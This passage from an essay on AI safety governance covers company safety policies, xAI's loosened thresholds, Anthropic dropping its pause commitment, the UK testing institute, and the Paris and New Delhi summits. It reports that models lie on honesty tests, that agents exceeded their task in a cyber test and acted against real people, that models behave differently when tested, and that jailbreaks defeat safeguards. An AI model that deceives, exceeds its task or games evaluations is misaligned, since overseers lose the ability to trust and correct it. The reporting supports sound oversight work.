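| The Midas Project, February 2025 | Seoul promises of 16 signers | Letter grades | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | Public evidence on the White House promises, 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no questions | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Text of 12 safety policies | 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
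| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Policies, research and conduct of 9 companies | 37 indicators, seven graders | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

All four checks ranked Anthropic or OpenAI first, which is mildly reassuring about the methods. None of the graders could inspect a company's internal practices.

### One company, promise by promise

Elon Musk's company xAI is an example of how much a company's grade depends on the grader's interpretation. The facts in the table come from Stelling and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's monitoring.

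| Seoul promise | What xAI did | What a grader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy before Paris | Published a draft in February 2025 and a full version in August | Does a draft count? |
| I. Assess risks before release | Released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on its tests | Did xAI skip tests, or only fail to publish them? |
| II. Set thresholds | Set a limit on how often a model may lie, but removed some thresholds that were in the draft | Are the remaining ones enough? |
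| III. Explain safeguards | Wrote that it had "appropriate" information security, with no detail | How much detail makes an explanation? |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy above a threshold | Released a coding model that exceeded the limit on lying | Did the limit apply to that model? |
| V. Keep investing in safety | Showed no evidence of a meaningful safety team, according to the index | How much is enough? |
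| VI. Assign responsibility | Promised to review its own compliance regularly | Is a company accountable if it checks itself? |
| VII. Be transparent | Promised to share test results, then released Grok 4 without them | Was any of it too sensitive to publish? |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders, "if at all" | Wrote that it "may" give outside testers more information | Does "may" explain anything? |

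Paragraph IV should be the easiest to judge, because xAI had set a numerical limit. Under its August policy, as Gallagher describes it, the company could not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models do. She seems right, and a limit does little to restrain a company that can exempt itself.

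Graders also differ on whether xAI's policy contains a stopping rule. METR lists it among nine policies with conditions for halting a release, but the Future of Life Institute's graders found no procedure in it that links a breached threshold to a release decision. METR does not list it among the eight policies with conditions for halting development, which the Seoul text also covers.

Stelling and colleagues compared the February draft of xAI's policy with the final version from August. The draft had committed xAI to outside testing of its safeguards and to telling the police "immediately" about certain dangers. In the final version, xAI "may" do these things. Grok 4 had exceeded the cyber thresholds in the draft, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version a month later. The Seoul preamble allows a company to change its approach if it gives its reasons in public. Stelling and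 colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so this may be the most obvious breach of all.

### Disputes with no referee

Better-regarded companies have faced similar disputes. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to be rated "High" for cyber ability under its own policy. Critics said the policy therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which the company had no robust way to measure. Outside analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler read the policy and found it unambiguous.

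The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult puzzle test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked for them, Google first pointed to its evaluation of the older model, then said that it had also run further tests and that these confirmed the update was safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

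In each of these cases the company interpreted its own rule, and nobody had the authority to overrule it before release. A court or regulator might well have agreed with OpenAI's reading of the wording, but without one, the public has to decide whether to believe the company or its critics.

Governments were slow to get the access promised at Bletchley Park to test new models before release. In the spring of 2024, press reports said several companies had not yet given Britain's institute this access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August, and the two institutes later tested models from both companies before release. In August 2025, a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing the model's safety results at the same time. Google said it had kept its commitments.

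By 2026 OpenAI had the best grade for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. Testers' access still depends largely on the companies' consent. In the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues read, even the better provisions for outside testing of a model's abilities let the company decide against it.

Companies can also choose whether to tell governments about danger. OpenAI said in the index's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to warn one another of threats, security flaws and worrying new abilities. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, reported in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which members or what information.

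### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and provisions for regular risk reports and outside review. Anthropic has since revised it several times, and METR's *Published company policies* lists the current version as 3.4.

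The main reason was competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the argument that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that stops on its own falls behind without making the world much safer. This is the prisoner's dilemma described in the first section. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

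Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. He said that because crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, the company was under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. Still, this is a serious problem for any promise of this kind, because stricter consequences make a company more tempted to misread test results, at least while it evaluates its own models.

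In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not accept the cost. Gallagher thinks Anthropic proved them right. The graders of the *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and accused the companies of moving the goalposts. Stelling and colleagues are a little kinder to Anthropic, which explained its change at length, unlike xAI.

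It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke the promise it made at Seoul. The promise to stop, in paragraph IV, contains no exception for competitors. But the preamble treats everything in paragraphs I to VIII as an approach that may evolve, which, read literally, includes that promise. Anthropic gave its reasons publicly, as the preamble requires. Karnofsky also noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

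The defence is sound on the wording, but it is weaker as a reason for having signed, because competition was already well known in May 2024 and the governments that announced the promise presented it as a commitment to stop. A company may still show more restraint than its policy demands, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos, but outsiders cannot count on that.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said that he would support a pause. None of the three offered to pause first or defined what would trigger or end a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at once, on identical terms that others could verify. Companies cannot meet those conditions by themselves, so governments would have to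 arrange much of this.

### From promise to duty

Parts of the Seoul text have since become law, including in the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models can show they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to both. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety policies and follow them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core requirements in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

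| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Publish one before the Paris summit | Give one to the EU's AI Office | Publish one and comply with it |
| Thresholds | Set by each company, with government input "as appropriate" | Measurable levels, at least one of which the model has not reached | Each company describes how it defines and assesses them |
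| Serious incidents | "Work toward information sharing" | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalty | None | None in the code, but the Act behind it is binding | Up to $1 million per violation |

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. The duty to report improves on the Seoul commitments, since OpenAI, for one, had no such rule of its own. California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the Seoul text did not specifically mention.

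For a company worth $730 billion, the valuation Gallagher cites for OpenAI, a $1 million penalty is like a $1 fine for someone worth $730,000. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own policy.

A company that must obey its own policy also has a reason to write a weaker one, much as the orchestras in Downs and colleagues' example switched to easier pieces. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The stricter promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and two months later Anthropic removed the promise to pause from that too.

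### The Hiroshima code

The G7 has a separate code of conduct for the same companies, which is also voluntary. It dates from October 2023 and is part of what the G7 calls the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting scheme for the code. Companies fill in a long questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

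Each company that signed the Seoul commitments wrote its own document in its own terms, so graders needed dozens of criteria to compare them. The OECD's scheme avoids this problem by using the same questionnaire for every company. But a company can complete it honestly while describing poor practices, and the scheme has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop.

Only three of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had submitted substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, though all three are based in G7 countries. The three Chinese companies, which are outside the G7, had not reported either. The Seoul commitments did have signers from China and the United Arab Emirates, but Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute then published nothing.

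### Do promises prepare law or replace it?

Several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments saw them as a first step. Bengio said on the day that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, expected them to help lay the foundation for national laws. The earlier White House promises were also meant to last only until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

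The order of events fits this view. Companies wrote the first safety policies in 2023, sixteen companies promised one at Seoul in 2024, and most of those had published one by 2025. Lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York then made such policies part of their rules. Lawmakers can more easily require a document when a dozen examples exist, and companies that have publicly agreed to something similar find it harder to call a rule impossible. The summit probably deserves some of the credit, though lawmakers would have had three examples without it, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

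Others argue that voluntary promises take the place of stronger rules. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Gallagher objects that legislators have turned self-regulation into law, because the new laws let companies decide what their policies contain and do the checking themselves. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety policies or independent checks. If Congress did that, the United States would be left with mostly voluntary promises.

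The evidence so far supports the first view on publishing policies and reporting incidents, which went from voluntary promises to legal duties in about two years. It supports the second view on halting dangerous models. Companies' promises to do so weakened over the same period, and California's law does not restore them, because a company's policy can satisfy the law without containing such a promise. The US Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to force a leading model off the market in June 2026. It ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of the model's release.

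Gallagher's preferred remedy comes from financial auditing. In the United States, an expert non-profit board, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, and a federal regulator supervises the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which a government would set the results it wants and license private bodies to work out the technical methods and check them. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued against fixing detailed standards in law while the technology is changing so fast, and thinks technologists should take the lead. A licensed body could revise its standards every few months, which would answer much of his objection. It would also relieve companies of the pressure Karnofsky described, because someone else would interpret the test results.

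## Bodies that outlast the meeting: the safety institutes and the shared scientific report

Several governments now have institutes that test frontier models, so the companies are no longer the only ones checking their own work. None of these institutes can license a model or order a company to change one. Britain's is the best known. People often credit the summits with that institute and with the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Both have continued between meetings and through changes of government.

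### What the British institute does

The AI Security Institute, which Britain founded as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models before and after release. To measure what a model can do, staff give it a hard task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, without the safeguards that would normally make it refuse. They test the safeguards separately by looking for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer tried to prevent. The institute also lists research on whether models could copy themselves, do AI research unaided or evade attempts to control them.

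Its latest published test shows how hard it is to keep up with new models. The institute spent five months building "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company with valuable research. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not prove that either model could break into a well-guarded company. But because the best models passed the test the first time it was used, it can't measure how much better the next ones are.

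The institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. These sums are large for a government testing body but small compared with what the companies spend on the models.

DSIT (2026), the science department that ran the institute until this summer, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. That figure is a minimum, and ministers had already given it in October 2025, so it is little guide to the recent pace of testing. The government does not disclose most of the models on the list. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their newest models before release, the minister declined to give a "running commentary",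 according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of frontier models the institute sees before release.

### How much the summit added

Britain's testing body began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government funded in the spring of 2023, before the summit. It became an institute at the summit. According to the UK government, the institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. Britain would very probably have continued testing models without any summit.

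The summit did more to help governments gain access to models for testing and to encourage other countries to create institutes. More companies accepted government testing in principle, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. Japan, Singapore and others followed. Some of them might have done so anyway, but a fixed date and a host that wants other countries to join in give governments good reasons to announce something.

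It took time for the institute to get the access developers had agreed to give. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused access, despite their agreement at the summit.

### What came of the testing

The institute's main public output is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests. Models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. In some areas performance was doubling every eight months. Safeguards were improving too, but the testers found weaknesses in every system they examined.

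What developers did with the findings is better evidence of an outcome. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic that exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. Beaumont says the institute helped the developers fix critical ones. He was the institute's director when he wrote this, and the companies' own testers might have found some of the same flaws. Still, a fixed flaw is a definite change in a company's conduct, which is more than most summit promises have produced.

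The institute also gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations. Other governments' institutes and independent testers use it, which makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test.

Any effect on the danger itself is much harder to establish, because nobody can count the attacks prevented by fixing a jailbreak. Known failures are easier to count, and the MP Anneliese Dodds raised one in Parliament. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records her pointing out that the institute's work had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The institute could not have stopped them because it can't block a release, so her point is a criticism of its powers.

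Testing can also create risks. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people. It identified no resulting harm, but it paused its most dangerous cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned tests. By 1 October the institute could resume most of the work. It deserves some credit for publishing this, but a public body that asks companies for their most dangerous models has to show that it can contain them.

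### No power to stop a release

In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model if the institute judged that it seriously risked helping people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kanishka Narayan, the responsible minister, replied that Britain regulates AI at the point of use. According to Parallel Parliament, he mentioned rules on public procurement and laws against chemical and biological incidents, but no power to hold back a release.

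The institute also cannot require developers to hand over a model. That mattered little while they did so willingly, but in September 2026 the institute lost access twice. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, although American testers had seen it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Henry de Zoete, the institute's new director, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

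Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He suggested that this might not last, saying that with someone else's technology "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

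The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute relying on voluntary participation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* counters that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier and an earlier Mythos in April, so one missed model might not reflect a policy. The White House request made this argument look weaker, though it looked somewhat stronger after access was quickly restored.

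A British law requiring testing would help against a reluctant company. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan declined in August to rule one out. A law would help less against a reluctant American government. Britain could forbid the sale of an untested model at home, but the developer could still release it everywhere else, and its effects would reach Britain anyway. Voluntary testing also has an advantage, because companies that choose to cooperate may show testers more than a law would require, including how they built the safeguards. A sensible law would set a minimum and leave room for this voluntary cooperation.

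### The American centre

The United States has legal authority over frontier developers that Britain lacks, but its testing centre has less money and is in a less secure position. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This spring it hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs it. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August Congress began asking why. All this comes from an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

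According to two former officials, the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians could soften or suppress findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Both could be right, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed findings that are unpublished.

The centre is still active. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In October it helped publish ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. The same month its partner Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's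 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but still answered it.

The American government used other means when it restrained releases in June 2026. Besides the export-control order against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed, though Sam Altman told his staff that the company did not want this arrangement in the long run. A government can therefore stop a frontier model, but no summit created that power, and there is no agreed public standard for when to use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September.

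### Three bodies that dropped the word "safety"

| Body | Original name | Later names | Emphasis after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | AI Security Institute, 2025 | Weapons, cyber attacks and crime |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, 2026 | Standards, industry and national security |
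| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025 | Methods of testing |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The British name change was more substantive. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the government wanted a focus on risks with security implications and set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. But the institute's research changed less than its name, since it still studies whether models behave as intended and whether people can control them, the questions that worried the scientists of 2023.

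In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*). The move could give the institute's warnings more weight, or draw it into the prime minister's other plans for AI. In September Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

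### The network and its joint tests

The summits did more to create the network of safety institutes than to create the institutes themselves. The network grew out of a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which governments signed at Seoul in May 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, was not a member.

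The members chose four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion (ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes debut* (2024)). In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. The most useful finding was that small differences in how the testers set up the tests could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, with tests for leaks of private data, fraud and cyber attacks.

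An agreement between rivals would depend on technical details like this. If two institutes can get different scores from the same model because one gave it more attempts, a government that dislikes a result can blame the method. The exercises showed that even friendly institutes, testing a model anyone could download, had to work to get comparable results. The exercises did not test an unreleased model whose owner wanted a particular score.

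In December 2025 the network took its new name and made Britain its coordinator. The United States was still a member, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), though the Trump administration's dislike of international AI bodies had made that uncertain. The network later met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation. Members don't have to follow it or share their own test results. When Britain lost access in September 2026, the network gave it no right to American results.

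### How Bengio's report works

Governments at Bletchley Park asked for a report on what scientists know about the risks of frontier AI. Bengio chairs the report, chose its writers and has final responsibility for the text. Participating governments and international organisations each nominate an adviser to a panel that comments on drafts, and companies and civil-society groups also comment. The writers synthesise existing research and do not recommend policies.

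An interim version appeared shortly before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The British institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026).

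The UN climate panel, which Ho and colleagues considered as a model in 2023, works differently.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of writers | The chair | A bureau that governments elect, mostly from government nominations |
| Government role in the text | Nominees comment on drafts | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Final say | The chair | All member governments, by consensus |
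| Pace | About once a year, with shorter updates | A full assessment every five to seven years |

Line-by-line approval by governments would probably ruin a report on AI, because the subject changes in months and a government that is home to a leading developer could hold up any sentence that might hurt that developer. Bengio's writers can publish a disagreement instead of negotiating it away. The drawback is that a government can dismiss the report as the opinion of Bengio and his colleagues.

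The United States took part in the first edition of the shared scientific report but declined to back the second in 2026. The second edition came out anyway, which it could not have done under the climate panel's rules.

### What the editions concluded, and who used them

The 2025 edition sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. It reported that experts agreed capabilities were rising quickly but disagreed about the loss of human control, which some thought implausible and others likely. It also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may mean adopting measures that turn out to be useless, while waiting for proof may leave too little time to respond.

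A year between editions proved too long, so the writers added two updates in the autumn of 2025. The first covered the rapid gains developers were getting by letting models use more computation on each problem. The second covered safeguards and found that skilled attackers could still get past them about half the time with ten attempts.

By the 2026 edition, the evidence was firmer on several points. Developers had released some models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Some models could also tell a test from real use and behave differently, which undermines the kind of testing the institutes do. The report described several imperfect layers of defence and recommended no single one.

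The clearest case of a government using the report is in California. The governor's expert advisers on frontier AI borrowed its three kinds of risk for their June 2025 report, and the legislature drew on their work for SB 53, the law on safety policies. In Europe, the report's influence is harder to separate from that of Bengio himself, who also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. The law and the code might have been just as strong without the report, but it probably saved the drafters some time and gave them a description of the risks that was hard to dismiss as the view of one company or campaign.

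The report would not exist in this form without the Bletchley Park summit. Scientists would have kept writing surveys of AI risk, as Bengio and others already had, but advisers from rival governments would probably not have commented on the same draft. That has some value if a shared view of the danger can slow the AI race. So far there is little sign that the report has changed the views of the governments that matter most. In September 2026, Trump dismissed warnings from leading AI figures and called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme".

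The report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition describes the models of 2025, and the British institute's tests show how much has changed since. The institute called the progress since April 2026 "striking" and reported that the two Astra models had done original security research without human help, which it had not seen before. Half of the secretariat is based at the institute, so it could readily include new results in shorter, more frequent updates. These updates would make the secretariat depend even more on companies giving the institute access to their models, and on the British government continuing to fund both bodies. The UN now has its own scientific panel, which could take over some of the work if Britain lost interest.

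## What changed when the host changed: Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

Matt Clifford told MPs in 2023 that later hosts would decide whether the AI summits stayed focused on safety, and he was right. The series has no charter, members or secretariat. Each host picks the name, agenda and guests, and finds the money. It has no duty to follow up on promises from the last meeting.

Even the choice of host is informal. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Swiss communications and foreign ministries, describes a loose "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, in which the current host has the main say over who hosts next. Switzerland first signalled its interest at Bletchley Park. It began courting Indian officials in December 2024, co-chaired some of India's working groups, and budgeted 130,000 francs for its bid, including an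 exhibition stand in New Delhi. In December 2025 it still had no official answer, and other countries also wanted the 2027 summit. A country in that position has little reason to press the current host about past promises.

The papers also list Switzerland's aims as host: to show off its research and companies, to act as a bridge-builder between rival powers, and to protect Geneva's standing while UN headquarters was trying to pull digital policy towards New York. They mention controlling AI's risks under these aims, but not as an aim in itself. Britain also had national reasons for hosting, which happened to favour a focus on safety, while other hosts have had different strengths to display.

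### Paris: from safety to action

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest; the future of work; innovation and culture; trust; and global governance. Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley Park, but in Paris it was part of the trust theme.

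The largest announcements were investment pledges. Macron presented €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across Europe. UVEK and EDA describe the leading participants as outbidding one another. Some of these investors would probably have spent the money anyway, and others may never spend it. In the racing game, such pledges help the players to race. A much smaller sum, $400 million, went towards starting Current AI, a foundation that supports AI for public purposes.

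In the final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, governments said they wanted AI to be accessible, open, safe and trustworthy, to benefit workers and to use little energy. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration back global push for* (2026) reports 61 signatories, including China, India and the African Union.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. American officials published no detailed objection to the statement, so his speech is the best evidence of their reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions of national security. Britain may also have wanted to stay close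 to Washington, but it did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and its stated objection is what one would expect from the host of the Bletchley Park summit.

Safety researchers were disappointed. Yoshua Bengio said the summit had missed a chance to take the major risks seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity. He thought AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that governments were moving too slowly to be ready.

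They had a specific reason to complain. The companies that signed at Seoul had agreed to publish their safety policies by the Paris summit, and governments had meant to work out proposals on severe risks before then. The first full edition of Bengio's report had just come out, giving the leaders a scientific basis for examining the policies. In their statement, the leaders praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but didn't say who had kept them. A watchdog group determined that nine days later.

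### New Delhi: seven themes and no deadlines

About 150 people attended the Bletchley Park summit. India opened its AI Impact Summit to 300,000, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The Brookings contributors took part in the summit and found it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". S. Krishnan, a senior Indian official, said the aim was to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI.

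India organised the summit around people, planet and progress, and around seven more detailed themes. The final text attaches at least one initiative to each theme (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

| Theme | Initiative | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to AI | Took note of it |
| Economic growth and social good | A platform for copying successful uses of AI | Took note of it |
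| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of tools, tests and good practice | Recognised its development |
| Science | A network of institutions using AI in research | Took note of it |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons | Took note of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a guide to workforce development | Took note of both |
| Resilience and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI, and a guide to infrastructure | Recognised the first, took note of the second |

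The declaration contains no sums of money, deadlines or obligations. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk". The governments came closest to discussing either by noting that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important.

Far more governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration than had endorsed the earlier texts. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on 21 February. The embassy's list has 89: 87 states, the EU, and a UN fund for agricultural development. By the second half of March, the Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), reported 91.

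The United States was among them, although it had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. Its delegate, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He was there mostly to sell other countries American chips, cloud services and models on which to build their own "sovereign" AI systems, with new channels of public finance to help them pay.

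Brookings reads the signature as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. That may be right, but the signature is weak evidence for it, because the text sets no rules and Kratsios could consistently sign it while rejecting global governance. The signature does keep the United States in the summit series, which looked doubtful after Paris.

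China signed too. It had sent a vice-premier to Paris, but its delegation to New Delhi was low-key and most of its leading companies were absent, perhaps partly because the summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year.

Indian and foreign AI companies made two voluntary promises. They would share anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They would also work with governments on datasets and tests for languages and cultures that developers have neglected, with each company free to choose its methods (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). The language work is useful because a model that behaves well in English can fail in Hindi or Swahili, and so can its safeguards. But neither promise commits companies to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, as the Seoul promise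 did.

Safety was still discussed in New Delhi. Bengio presented the second edition of his report, and participants at several side events on testing complained that the available tests were becoming inadequate for new models.

### The three declarations side by side

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsements | 28 countries and the EU | 61 countries and organisations | 88 on 21 February, 91 by late March |
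| United States and China | Both | China only | Both |
| Catastrophic harm | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Loss of control | Named, as difficulty in keeping AI to human intentions | Not named | Not named |
| Main promise | To cooperate on understanding frontier risks | To narrow digital divides and study AI's effects on work and energy | To cooperate on spreading the benefits of AI |
| Earlier promises | None to review | Noted, without a review | Not mentioned |
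| Next summit | Promised for 2024 | Announced by India, outside the text | Announced by Switzerland, outside the text |

None of these texts would have restrained a developer, and the Bletchley Declaration was already vague. The later two left out the shared description of the danger, which was the most useful part of the first declaration.

### Dilution, or the price of a bigger room

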